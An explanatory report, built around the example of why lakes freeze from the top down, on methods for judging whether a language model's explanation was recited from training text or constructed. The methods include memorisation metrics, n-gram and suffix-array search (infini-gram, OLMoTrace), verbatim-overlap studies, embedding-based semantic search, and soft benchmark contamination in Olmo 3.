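# How to tell whether a language model's explanation was recited or constructed

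## What reciting and constructing an explanation mean

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Millions of people now use such models, through chatbots like ChatGPT, to explain things such as why bread rises or why lakes freeze from the top down. The explanations are often correct and nearly always fluent, but they don't show how the model produced them. A model that explains the frozen lake well may have recited an explanation that appeared many times in its training text, or it may have constructed one from what it had learned about water, density and heat.

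An explanation is *recited* if the model retrieved its content from its training text, word for word or in paraphrase. It is *constructed* if the model put it together for the case at hand. ("Generated" would not distinguish the two, since a language model generates all its text.) *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar contrast and looks for the difference by changing the rules of familiar tasks, for example by asking for sums in base 9.

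*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers make a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network (a large web of simple numerical units joined by adjustable weights) receives text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words. At every point in the text, the network predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In posttraining, developers train the network further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. Here, "training text" means everything from both stages. To write, the finished model computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats.

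That procedure is the same whether the explanation is recited or constructed. After "Water is densest at about", the token "4" will get a high probability if the weights have in effect stored that sentence, or if they hold a more general record of how water behaves. Even finding the passage in the training text does not show which of these happened. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that includes the question "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that later prints those digits may have stored them or done the arithmetic.

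The opposite mistake is to conclude that because developers pretrain models to predict tokens, models only predict tokens and therefore cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The training objective shapes a model but does not describe everything the model learns to do.

This report covers a model's explanations of things in the world. A model can also explain its own behavior, for instance when a user asks why it recommended one book over another. Whether that explanation matches the computation that took place is a separate problem with its own methods, since a model could explain something about lakes correctly and still be wrong about how it arrived at its answer.

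### From copying to deriving

This report uses a freezing lake as its example throughout. In autumn, cold air cools the water at the lake's surface, which becomes denser and sinks, and warmer water rises to replace it. This turnover continues until the whole lake is near 4°C, the temperature at which fresh water is densest. Below 4°C, water expands as it cools, so the coldest water stays at the surface, where it reaches 0°C and freezes. Ice is about nine-tenths as dense as water, so it floats and insulates the water below from the cold air. Lakes therefore seldom freeze to the bottom unless they are shallow.

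Suppose a model answers, "Water is heaviest near 4°C, so colder water stays on top and freezes there, and the floating ice keeps the rest of the lake from freezing."

If the model reproduced this exact sentence from a school science page in its training text, the answer is a *verbatim copy*. If the page puts it differently ("because water reaches its greatest density at about 4°C, the coldest layer remains at the surface") and the model changed the words but kept the facts and their order, the answer is a *paraphrase*. Both are recited explanations.

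A model may instead have used a *learned outline with new details filled in*. Many texts explain why something gathers at the top of something else, such as smoke under a ceiling, oil on vinegar, or cream on milk. They share an outline: one part is lighter than the rest, so it rises and gathers at the top. A model that has learned this outline can fill in cold water and ice. Such outlines resemble what some philosophers call argument patterns, which are reusable explanations with blanks to fill.

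In *recombination*, the pieces come from several sources, and no single passage contains the whole explanation. The model has the 4°C figure from a chemistry text, the fact that ice floats from a page about icebergs, and the fact that ice insulates from an article on how fish survive the winter. The model adds only the links between these pieces, including the word "so".

In *derivation*, the model works from more basic facts, without a whole or partial account of freezing lakes to draw on. It uses the relation between water's temperature and density, the principle that a lighter fluid rises above a denser one, and the fact that heat flows from warm to cold. From these it works out that the turnover must stop near 4°C and that ice must therefore form at the surface. It might also go beyond the question and work out that ice thickens more slowly as winter goes on, because thicker ice lets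 less heat through.

A model could have produced the quoted sentence in any of these ways, and real answers probably mix them, with some clauses copied and others derived. Copying and paraphrasing are clearly reciting, and derivation is clearly constructing. Filling in an outline and recombining are harder to classify, and critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" would place recombination much closer to copying than its defenders would.

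Morris and colleagues have tried to turn a neighbouring distinction into a measurement. They start from the fact that a model can compress text: the more probable the model finds a passage, the fewer bits it takes to encode. They then bring in a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the kind of text in question, and compute

memorisation of a passage = bits needed with the reference model alone − bits needed with the reference model and the trained model together.

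Whatever the trained model saves beyond the reference counts as memory of that particular passage, and the rest counts as generalisation. This division is sensible for a phone number or a private letter, but probably not for the lake explanation. In the experiments on real text, the reference is a larger model with much broader training. Such a model would have seen the lake explanation many times, so an answer the trained model has memorised could be counted as generalisation. The measure separates memory of one page from what is common to many pages, but a model can also recite an explanation it learned from many pages.

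### Where it came from, and whether the model understands it

Whether a model recited or constructed an explanation is a separate question from whether it understands the explanation. A physics teacher may repeat a textbook sentence word for word and still be able to answer any question a pupil asks about it. A constructed explanation may also be bad. Without having read it anywhere, a model could reason that a lake freezes from the top because its surface is nearest the cold air and so cools first. By that reasoning every liquid would freeze from the top down, but most substances are denser as solids than as liquids, so their first crystals sink.

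In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and they ask anyone who makes a claim about understanding to name both. Here the system is the trained model by itself, without internet access. A model with access could copy its answer from a page it had just opened, which raises different questions. The target is why lakes freeze from the top down. This is much narrower than "water" or "physics", and success on it would not justify a claim that the model understands either.

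Their scheme divides accounts of the relation into two families. Model-based accounts define understanding by what the system has inside it, such as a representation of how density depends on temperature, while ability-based accounts define it by what the system can do. Either kind may add requirements about the system's history or about subjective experience.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance. On a particular test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%. Someone who thinks test scores are at least part of what understanding is will rank LOOK-UP higher. Someone who treats them only as indirect evidence may prefer EQUATION, because it captures how distance depends on time. LOOK-UP fails on any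 time missing from its table, while EQUATION can still give an answer. Since LOOK-UP gets the higher score with stored answers, a high score alone doesn't prove that a model worked things out.

*Explanatory understanding* is a grasp of why something is so, shown by applying the explanation to new cases as well as stating it. A model that understands the frozen lake should be able to say where a fish would find the warmest water in January (near the bottom, at about 4°C). The definition draws on the philosopher James Woodward's idea, as reported by Chen and colleagues, that grasping a system comes down to being able to answer "What if things had been different?" It does not settle whether answering such questions *is* understanding, as an ability-based account holds, or is only evidence of something internal.

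What they call an "etiological" requirement on understanding is easy to confuse with the question of origin. The requirement is that a system's abilities have the right causal connection to the target, here actual lakes, perhaps by way of the people who wrote about them. The question of origin is simply which texts, if any, supplied this answer.

### The lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument that no number of questions can settle where an answer came from, at least as a matter of logic. He was criticizing the Turing test, the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its typed conversation passes for a person's.

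Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines programmers who give a machine a list of every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense. The list is enormous but finite. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on. Every reply is sensible, yet the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". It is like a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. If the list included conversations about the lake, with a good reply to every follow-up that fits into an hour, the machine would explain the ice and defend the explanation as well as any physicist. However impressive a series of answers is, we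 can't rule out from the answers alone that somebody stored them all beforehand.

Block considered the objection that his machine would be too large to build. An hour of talk allows roughly 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and that a merely possible machine is enough to refute such a claim.

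The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that such a machine is conceivable and asks how long a conversation it could hold in our universe. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he assumes one bit of storage for every smallest physically meaningful volume of space and, rounding generously upward, gets 10<sup>200</sup> bits for the whole universe. The table doubles in size with each bit of conversation it covers, so it would fill the universe after log₂ 10<sup>200</sup>, or about 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, so the limit is about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to speak. Even if his estimate of the universe's capacity were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table would run out after about 4,000 characters. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he also counts the time signals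 need to cross so large a store, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds.

Other philosophers reject an earlier step in Block's argument. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. But Shieber's reply is the one that matters in practice, and it easily extends to language models. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. They mention one model of that size whose training text fills about 7 terabytes, nearly two thousand times as much. The comparison is rough because the rate comes from experiments on far smaller models. Text also compresses well, though hardly well enough to close the gap. Millière and Buckner conclude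 that language models are not literal "Blockheads", as Block's machine is usually nicknamed, and add that they demonstrably produce text that their training text does not contain.

A model cannot have stored an answer to every question, but it could very easily have stored one to "Why do lakes freeze from the top down?" By Shieber's figure for English, an explanation of 300 characters comes to about 300 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that would take up fewer than a hundred of the model's billions of parameters. Shieber's argument also depends on the questioner being free to ask anything. He points out that if the questioner keeps to a line of conversation that the machine's makers prepared for, the result is a "cooked demo", convincing to onlookers but worthless as evidence. The lake question is close to an accidental cooked demo, because schoolbooks and science columns have answered it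 for generations.

So the serious alternative to construction is that the model remembers explanations for popular questions and has some skill at adapting them to similar ones. This assumes less than a table of all conversations. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptic who takes this view, arguing that models do well on cases that sufficiently resemble their training examples and become unreliable as the resemblance decreases.

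### What a test result is worth

Even if no test can rule out storage, a test can make it less likely, and Shieber borrows a method from computer science for measuring by how much. Suppose someone claims to be able to tell two complicated networks apart, and you doubt that the networks differ. You secretly pick one, scramble the arrangement of its points and ask which it was. If the networks differ, a person who can tell them apart will be right every time, but if they are the same network drawn twice, the person can only guess and will be right half the time. The probability of guessing correctly *k* times in a row is 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup>. Ten correct answers don't logically prove that the person can tell the networks apart, but they are about a thousand times more likely from someone who can than from someone who is guessing.

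That comparison is a likelihood ratio. For explanations it reads

P(evidence | constructed) / P(evidence | recited),

the probability of the test result if the model constructed its explanation, divided by the probability of the same result if the model recited it. Multiply the odds you held before the test by this ratio and you have the odds you should hold after it. A ratio above 1 favours construction and a ratio below 1 favours recitation. At exactly 1 the test has told you nothing.

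Suppose, to use invented numbers, that models which constructed their lake explanation answer a certain unfamiliar follow-up question correctly 80% of the time, and models which recited it do so 20% of the time. A correct answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Someone who began at even odds should now think construction four times as likely as recitation, a probability of 80%. If both kinds of model answer the original question fluently 95% of the time, a fluent answer has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate.

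The 20% in that illustration may be too low. It assumes that most models that recite an explanation don't understand it, but a model can do both, like the physics teacher. If 60% of reciting models could handle the follow-up, the ratio would shrink to about 1.3. A correct answer would still be good evidence that the model understands why the lake freezes from the top, but very weak evidence of whether it recited or constructed the explanation.

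Repeated tests help less than the network game suggests. The rounds of that game are independent, so their ratios multiply. But the answers to five follow-up questions about the lake may all be on the same web page, and a model that has memorized the page will pass all five as easily as one. The strength of the evidence also depends on what "recited" means. A model that fills in a learned outline may easily answer a question that a verbatim copyist would almost certainly fail, so a pass can be strong evidence against copying but weak evidence for derivation. In each case the denominator of the ratio, the chance that a reciting model would have produced the same result, is the difficult number, and nobody can estimate it well without some idea of what the model has read.

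## Searching the training text for the explanation's words

The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on an explanation is to search the training text for it. Pasting a sentence from the explanation into a web search engine is only a rough check, because the engine covers a different body of text and may not return every page that contains the sentence. A reliable search has to find every exact match in the whole training text, which for a large model is trillions of tokens long.

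### How to search trillions of tokens

The search program splits the training text into tokens, much as a language model does. A run of *n* consecutive tokens is an *n-gram*, so "freeze from the top" is a 4-gram if each word is one token. In principle, a program could list every n-gram in the text and how often it occurs, and look up pieces of the explanation in the list. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of such a list at 28 terabytes for the 5-grams in a text of 1.4 trillion tokens. The list grows almost exponentially with *n*, and a sentence in an explanation can easily be 30 tokens long.

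Their search engine, infini-gram, uses a *suffix array* instead. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end, and a suffix array records where each suffix starts, with the suffixes in alphabetical order. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying how models work, use the word "banana" as an example, with a $ to mark the end and the letters numbered from 0:

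| Suffix, in alphabetical order | Starts at letter |
|---|---|
| $ | 6 |
| a$ | 5 |
| ana$ | 3 |
| anana$ | 1 |
| banana$ | 0 |
| na$ | 4 |
| nana$ | 2 |

The suffixes that begin with "ana" are next to each other in the table, so the program can count how often "ana" occurs by finding where that block starts and ends. The block contains two suffixes, so "ana" occurs twice, at letters 3 and 1. The program finds each edge of the block the way a person finds a name in a phone book, by opening it in the middle, choosing the correct half and repeating. Each step halves what is left to search, so finding one edge takes only about 42 steps even in a text of 4.6 trillion tokens.

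Infini-gram does the same with tokens in place of letters. Its index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for a text of 1.4 trillion tokens. Building an index of that size took about two days on one large computer. Counting a string then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the string is. Liu, Min and colleagues indexed four open collections of text, about 5 trillion tokens in all, and put a search page for them online.

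### From matching strings to source documents

Infini-gram counts how often a string chosen by the user appears in the training text. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes a model's whole answer and automatically finds the strings in it that also appear in the training text. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training text is public. For the largest of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining through posttraining (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

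OLMoTrace looks for *maximal matching spans*. A matching span is a sequence of whole words within one sentence of the answer that also appears word for word in the training text. It is maximal if no longer matching span contains it. If "lakes freeze from the top down" is a matching span, "freeze from the top" also matches, but OLMoTrace reports only the longer string.

An answer of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 possible spans, too many to look up one by one, so OLMoTrace runs only one search for each starting point. It searches for the whole string from that point to the end of the answer. The training text will almost never contain such a long string, but the search still finds where the string would belong in the alphabetical order. One of the two neighbours there must share the longest possible opening with the string, and that opening is the longest match from this starting point.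 The searches run in parallel, and the program then discards any span that lies inside another.

Most of the remaining spans are uninteresting, so OLMoTrace filters them. It multiplies together the training-text frequencies of each span's tokens and keeps the spans with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This rule favors long spans and spans with rare words. The developers also tried keeping the longest spans regardless of their words, but that led to less relevant documents.

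OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents for every span it keeps. It merges overlapping spans and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that favours documents sharing uncommon words with the question and the answer. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the steps through retrieval took an average of 4.46 seconds. The top-ranked documents were only moderately relevant, with an average score of 1.82 from GPT-4o for the first one on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's ratings mostly agreed with those of a human expert who had rated an earlier version. A page can therefore share a string with an explanation but be about something else.

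### Verbatim overlap, and a marked-up example

*Verbatim overlap* expresses the matches as a single number. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, compute

verbatim overlap = characters of the answer that lie in a matching string of at least 50 characters / all characters of the answer.

The measured length of a match excludes any text already in the user's question, since a model can copy that from the question.

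The minimum match length greatly affects the result, and researchers set it differently. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) counts only runs of at least five words, because shorter ones often recur by coincidence. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) uses a minimum of 25 characters in its adaptation of Aerni and colleagues' method.

Suppose a model writes the following, and a search of its training text finds the strings shown in bold. The matches are invented, and a real search would probably return more.

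> **One of the most important properties of water is that it** is densest at about 4°C. Colder water therefore stays at the surface, and **lakes freeze from the top down**. The ice then **lies over the lake like a quilt over a sleeping pike**.

The bold strings are 56, 30 and 52 characters long, and the whole passage is 229. With a minimum of 50 characters, the 30-character string about lakes does not count, so the overlap is (56 + 52) / 229, or 47%. With a minimum of 25, all three strings count and the overlap is 60%.

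The opening and the quilt contribute almost equally to the 47%, but the quilt is much stronger evidence of copying. Thousands of people could independently write "One of the most important properties of water is that it", but it is very unlikely that two people independently compared lake ice to a quilt over a sleeping pike.

A rough calculation shows why stock phrases can match by chance. A string that carries *b* bits of information should turn up by accident about once in every 2<sup>*b*</sup> places. Aerni and colleagues searched 10 terabytes of web text, which has about 10<sup>13</sup>, or 2<sup>43</sup>, places where a string could begin, so a string that carries fewer than about 43 bits will usually appear in that text by chance. English carries about one bit per character, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon, which puts the limit at about 43 characters for an average string.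 Stock phrases carry less information than average because each word makes the next one easy to guess, so they can match by chance even at 56 characters. The quilt and pike examples carry much more, so they are less likely to match by chance.

Measurements on human writing support this. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human documents with a collection of 360 billion tokens, after removing from it any document that overlapped too heavily with them. At a typical point in the human text, the previous six tokens also appeared in the same order somewhere in the collection. Aerni and colleagues found that nearly all texts, by both people and models, contain a match of 30 characters, the length of "lakes freeze from the top down".

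The example's most important step, "Colder water therefore stays at the surface", matches nothing in the training text. The overlap would still be about 47% if that step were wrong, or if it were the only step the model had constructed. A reader trying to tell whether a model recited an explanation should check which parts match before considering the percentage.

### How much models copy when they explain

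In 2024, Aerni and colleagues measured how much models copy when nobody is trying to make them. They gave 3,696 ordinary prompts, covering 15 kinds of writing, to models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families. A thousand of the prompts were questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. None of the developers had disclosed their training text, so the researchers searched web pages from before March 2022 instead. They treat their results as a lower bound, because the models may also have learned from newer pages and private sources.

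On average, between 7% and 15% of a model's output overlapped with the web text. Expository writing, which includes explanations, tutorials, news and encyclopedia articles, overlapped 3 to 10 times as much as creative writing. Prompts for encyclopedia articles had the highest average, at over 27%. Only about 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. In one of these, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes.

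For comparison, the researchers took 1,000 explanations that people had written on the same forum in the summer of 2024, too late to appear in the web text or any of the models' training text. The median overlap for these human explanations was zero, so at least half of them contained no match of 50 characters. On the same questions, the models' medians were above zero and reached 7.5%, and their averages were also higher than the human average. The human baseline can include copying as well as chance matches. In film reviews the human average was over 7%, mostly because some reviewers had pasted in other people's reviews.

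The gap between people and models might arise only because models write in a more conventional style than people on Reddit do, and so use more stock phrases. In another experiment, the researchers asked the models for news articles about real events, some from before the end of their training and some from after it. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Since the same models wrote both sets, presumably in the same style, much of the difference must come from memory. But the models cannot have copied the overlapping text in the later articles from reports of those events, so for news at least, a large part of the overlap is stock wording or comes from older stories.

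Other researchers measure novelty instead, as the share of n-grams in a model's output that do not occur in its training text. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues measured it in 2023 with a program called RAVEN. In 2024 William Merrill, Noah Smith and Yanai Elazar built another program, Rusty-DAWG, and also studied the probabilities that models assign to n-grams from their training text. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) describes a later measure that combines novelty with a rating of quality. Including quality is sensible because random words would score very high on novelty alone.

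With explanations, the more likely mistake is to judge a constructed one as recited because its phrases appear in the training text. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) lists expressions that expert writers judged creative even though their n-gram novelty was low. Scientific explanations are even less likely to use unusual words, because "maximum density" and "less dense than" are the standard terms. A model that derived its account of the frozen lake from basic physics would probably still write much of it in textbook phrases.

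More recent measurements cover narrower tasks. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gave GPT models, including GPT-6-sol, the title and abstract of published papers about language technology and asked for the full paper. Outside the abstract, the generated papers shared almost no 13-word strings with the originals, although some of the originals dated from 2019 and were probably in the training text. But the study compared each generated paper with only one original, so it would have missed anything the models copied from elsewhere. A single research paper also appears in training text much less often than the explanation of why lakes freeze from the top.

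In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used an OLMo model, so they could search its training text. They asked the model to reason step by step about moral dilemmas and decide whether an action was permissible, then used OLMoTrace to look for matches between the training text and 26,382 of its English answers. Only about 3.1% of the tokens were in matching spans, though this is hard to compare with the 27% for encyclopedia articles because it doesn't use the same 50-character rule. Most of the matches were in the reasoning. The final judgments had far fewer, but they may be only a few words long, which leaves little room for a match. Correct and incorrect judgments had nearly the same overlap.

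Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from many sources and seldom reproduces any of them directly. Their result is evidence against word-for-word copying, but much weaker evidence against paraphrase, which an exact search misses.

### When the wording changes

Small changes to computer code can hide its source. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code and tried to trace each one to its source. To imitate a model that adapts code to a user's project, they gave each frequently repeated word, such as a variable name, a one in five chance of being replaced with a random string throughout the fragment.

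They scored each method by how high it ranked the true source. First place earned 100%, second 50%, third 33%, and so on. On fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace's method averaged 44%, while their own system averaged about 90%. OLMoTrace's method scored lower because each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many other files also contain, so the true source no longer stands out. On fragments of only 7 tokens, which seldom contain a new name, OLMoTrace did better than their system. They describe these tests as preliminary and report no OLMoTrace score for code with its original names, so it isn't clear how much of the gap the renaming caused.

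The same thing would happen to an explanation if a model wrote "pond" for "lake" and "heaviest" for "densest". The explanation would have the same content and source, but few or no long matches in the training text. Finding the page it came from would then require searching for *semantic duplicates*, passages with the same content in different words.

Some models avoid long matches because their developers or users have told them to. When Aerni and colleagues instructed models to write text that nobody could find online, the average overlap for the Llama models fell from around 16% to around 6%. Such an instruction changes the wording of an explanation, but there is little reason to think it makes a model work out an explanation it would otherwise have remembered.

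Training can have a similar effect. *ParaPO* (2025) describes training models not to reproduce their pretraining text. In one model, this lowered the overlap in strings of 11 words from 16.8% to 12.3% but hardly changed the overlap in strings of 5 words. The researchers suspect that the model still begins to copy a passage, then departs from it once the copied string gets long. If so, an exact search that counts only long matches would miss much of what the model remembers.

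A model can even reproduce a passage exactly without having trained on any of its n-grams. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), models trained on sequences designed to share no n-grams with a chosen text could still complete that text word for word. This is unlikely to happen often by accident, but a model may have learned the exact wording from its training text even when a search finds no match.

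### What a match is worth

A long match with unusual wording is strong evidence of copying, while a stock phrase has a likelihood ratio near 1 and so is almost no evidence either way. In one of the more distinctive matches in the 2024 study, GPT-4o wrote "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", a string found on only a handful of web pages. It probably comes from the popular but mistaken idea that microwave ovens heat food by matching the natural frequency of water molecules. A shared mistake like this is better evidence of recitation than a shared correct statement, because a model that worked from the physics should not have made the mistake.

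Even a strong match is evidence only about the words it covers. Liu, Blanton and colleagues describe an OLMo model that correctly solved a problem from a mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found one line of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10, word for word in the model's posttraining text. As with the digits of 2<sup>100</sup>, the model may have remembered the line or done the calculation. Either way, we would not know how the model recognized that the problem called for this calculation, which is the part a student would find hard. Barez and colleagues similarly note that exact matching in general can find pieces of an answer in the training text but does not show how the model combined them.

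Liu and colleagues also warn against treating the documents that OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the answer. If fifty pages contain the sentence about the quilt and the pike, the model may have learned it from any or all of them. Other methods, such as *influence functions*, estimate how much a particular document contributed by calculating how the answer would change if that document had counted for more in training.

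The biggest practical obstacle is that most developers of leading models do not publish their training text. Researchers can search a large collection of web pages instead, as Aerni and colleagues did, but if they find no match, the model may still have read the sentence somewhere outside the collection. Much of today's web also dates from after chatbots arrived, so a page that matches a model's explanation may itself have been written by a model. Aerni and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their pages were from before March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. But a collection that old lacks the more recent text that newer models have read.

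## Searching the training text for the explanation's content

To find a source that a model has reworded, researchers search by meaning, usually in two stages. A program first picks out the training passages that seem closest in meaning to the model's explanation. A person or another language model then checks whether any of those passages contains the same explanation.

### Comparing passages by meaning

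The first stage uses an *embedding model*, a neural network that turns a passage into a long list of numbers called a vector, or embedding. Developers train it to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. "The pond iced over" and "the lake froze" should get similar vectors, even though the only word they share is "the".

You can picture each vector as an arrow. The usual measure of how close two passages are is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

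cosine similarity of *a* and *b* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|).

*a* · *b* is what you get by multiplying each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other and adding up the results. |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the vectors when drawn as arrows. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

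Real vectors often contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an embedding model gives a chatbot's lake explanation the vector (4, 3), a web page about ponds (3, 4) and a bread recipe (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The explanation has a similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 with the pond page and (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28 with the recipe, so the program ranks the pond page higher.

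Two passages on the same subject can have similar vectors even if they disagree. For example, the claim that lakes freeze from the top because the surface is nearest the cold air would probably get a vector close to that of the correct explanation, because both describe the same event and share many words. The second stage has to catch such cases.

### When two explanations are the same

For the second stage, the judge needs a definition of "the same". A workable one has three conditions: the passages must explain the same thing, name the same causes, and link those causes in the same way. Here are two explanations to compare:

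> Water is densest at about 4°C. Once a whole lake has cooled to that temperature, any colder water stays at the surface and freezes there. The ice floats and keeps the cold air from the water below.

> A pond freezes from the top down because water shrinks as it cools only until it is a few degrees above freezing. Then it expands, so the coldest water stays at the surface and freezes. The ice is lighter still, and it helps keep the water below from freezing.

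They don't have even two consecutive words in common, so an exact-match search would not connect them. Their content matches closely:

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thing explained | Why a lake freezes at the surface | Why a pond "gets its lid first" |
| Causes | Water is densest at about 4°C; ice floats | The liquid shrinks, then swells before it freezes; the crust is lighter still |
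| Link from density to ice | Colder water stays at the surface and freezes there | The coldest layer rides on top and hardens |
| Link from ice to the water below | The ice keeps the cold air out | The crust shields the depths |

The second explanation doesn't give the figure of 4°C, but it works as long as water starts to expand at some temperature above its freezing point.

"The surface is nearest the cold air, so it freezes first" fails the test because it gives a different cause for the same thing. A harder case is "Water expands below 4°C and again when it turns to ice, so ice that forms on the bottom floats up." This names the right causes but links them differently, with the ice forming at the bottom and rising. A judge who checked only for the right facts would accept it.

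A judge should also record which links in the explanation match, because a yes-or-no answer wouldn't show partial matches. If a model took the link about density from one page and the link about insulation from another, each page would match only part of the explanation.

Passing the test doesn't show that one explanation came from the other. Two physicists who have never met would explain the frozen lake in the same way, because both would be describing how lakes freeze.

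### Duplicate problems in the training text of Olmo 3

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report the largest search of this kind. They searched the training text of Olmo 3, one of the Allen Institute's open models, for duplicates of problems from benchmarks, the standard problem sets that developers use to compare models. Contamination means that the problems or their answers are in the training text, and the researchers call it *soft* when the text contains semantic duplicates.

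They count a training problem as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the benchmark problem. This definition covers more than the same content in different words, since it also includes a harder problem that contains the benchmark problem. In one pair they found, both problems require a program that flattens a nested list, which means turning a list that contains other lists into a single plain one. The code is quite different, because the benchmark's solution keeps a pile of items still to unpack, while the program in the training text runs itself again on every inner list.

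They used four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (programming contest problems), the murder mysteries from MuSR, and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles). They embedded all of Olmo 3's posttraining text and a random 1% of its pretraining text, about 260 gigabytes in total. This took about two days on eight powerful graphics processors.

For every MBPP and CodeForces problem, the researchers took the 0.1% of passages in each of five training datasets with the highest cosine similarity to the problem. Gemini 3 Flash judged 100 of these per dataset, either the closest 100 or a random sample. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, then checked the problem-passage pairs that Flash accepted.

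All the MBPP problems and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate, but the closest passage was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. Almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, and only 60% to 85% of those above 0.8 were. The researchers found no duplicates of the MuSR mysteries. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test problems in the posttraining text, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

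Developers try to remove benchmark problems before training, but most of their filters look for shared strings. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the duplicates they had found. The 50-character match that OpenAI used for GPT-4 removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, the highest rate for any single filter, but only 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

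The results depend on the judge. The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the first judge recognized at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. When the training problem was broader than the benchmark problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any group of non-duplicates. Because the judge missed more pairs than it wrongly accepted, the researchers treat their results as lower bounds.

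That is probably right for the number of duplicate pairs, but less certain for the share of problems with at least one duplicate. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated passages and reads 100 passages for each problem, it will find a false duplicate for about 63% of the problems that have no real one (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, if the errors are independent). In the hand check, the first judge accepted none of the 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs, but 23 is too few to rule out a 1% error rate. The second judge should have removed some of these errors. The MBPP result is more reliable, because the closest passage alone was a duplicate for about 90% of the problems.

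### What the duplicates do to scores

To find out whether semantic duplicates raise scores, the researchers split three of the benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained it further on a small set of examples) on either exact copies or newly written semantic duplicates of one half, then tested it on both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark. The table shows its accuracy in percent, with a range where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate.

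| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies: trained half / other half | After semantic duplicates: trained half / other half | Related benchmark: before / after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.3 / 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 50.1 / 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

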